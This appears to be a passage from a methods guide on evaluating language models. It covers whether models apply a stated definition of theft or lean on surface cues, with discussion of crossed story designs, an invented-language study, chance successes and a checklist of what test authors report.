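On a plain item, correct and wrong answers are equally informative. An odd item makes a wrong answer much weaker evidence but barely affects a correct one, because a model that knows the definition fails odd items 30% of the time instead of 5%. If odd items also make the sign-reliant model guess, its lucky guesses weaken the evidence from correct answers too, which removes most of the difference. A yes-or-no test therefore needs many correct answers before they are strong evidence that a model knows the definition, while a task with a long, specific answer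 may need only a few.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used tasks of the second kind. They described the rules of invented languages to language models without giving examples. The rules combined rare features with ones that no natural language has, so following familiar text patterns would often produce the wrong output. They were testing a strong version of the "stochastic parrots" claim, that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything language models produce.

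Zimmerman and colleagues ran each rule 50 times on each of five models, splitting the runs among three wordings for nearly every rule. The five included GPT-4o and counted the Qwen model twice, because it was tested with and without written reasoning. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most of the models followed most of the rules. In the translation tasks, some outputs in a language nobody had ever written matched the answer key exactly. Performance was uneven, but they call the result an existence proof because they needed only to show that such success is possible, and the many failures of other models don't disprove that.

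The models were given the rules, as they would be in a theft test with the definition in the prompt. Their success shows that a model can apply a description to unfamiliar material, but not that it has learned the definition of theft from its training. It is also little evidence of reliability, because a model that can do this may still fail often. The result refutes only the extreme view that models use nothing but word co-occurrence, and a model could go beyond co-occurrence and still use secrecy as its test for theft.

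Several things could undermine a similar inference from success on the toaster story. For example, the model may be relying on another sign, such as a sentence that denies permission. Stories in which somebody refuses permission but the guest leaves the toaster where it is would show whether it is.

A model may also have learned from puzzle books and benchmarks that strange stories are usually trick questions, and so give the opposite of the obvious answer. It would then get the toaster story right without applying the definition. The crossed design detects this habit because a model with it would do badly on odd congruent stories, where the obvious answer is right. The model in the example scored 84% on those stories, so it isn't using this as a general strategy.

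Repeated attempts are another problem because they give a model more chances to succeed by luck. This matters little when the right answer is a whole translated passage, which is hard to produce by luck, but it would invalidate a claim that a model "can" answer a yes-or-no question. Outside help can also change what a success shows, as it did when GPT-4 used code in the shuffled-alphabet dispute.

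### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about definitions and signs only if the test's authors publish enough to check it. For a test like the theft example, they should report:

- the definition they used, whether the models saw it, and which usual signs each story contains or contradicts;
- for each of the four cells, how many stories they wrote, how many they kept and why they dropped the others;
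- the average surprisal, length, and ratings of plausibility and wording in each cell, with the name of the scoring model and the questions put to the raters;
- whether the odd congruent stories are odd in the deciding fact or only in the background;
- accuracy in each cell for every model and for people, separately for thefts and non-thefts;
- both ways of splitting the gap, with intervals that allow for stories sharing a plot or an author;
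- the interaction in points and in log-odds, with its margin of error, even if it is too uncertain to interpret;
- the number of wordings and runs per story, and whether the models could reason at length or use tools;
- results of the comprehension checks, and accuracy among the stories each model understood;
- how many answers in the key they corrected after seeing the results, and whether they also rechecked a sample of the stories that models got right;
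- whether they are making a claim about knowledge or about reliability and, if it is about reliability, the mix of cases they expect in use.
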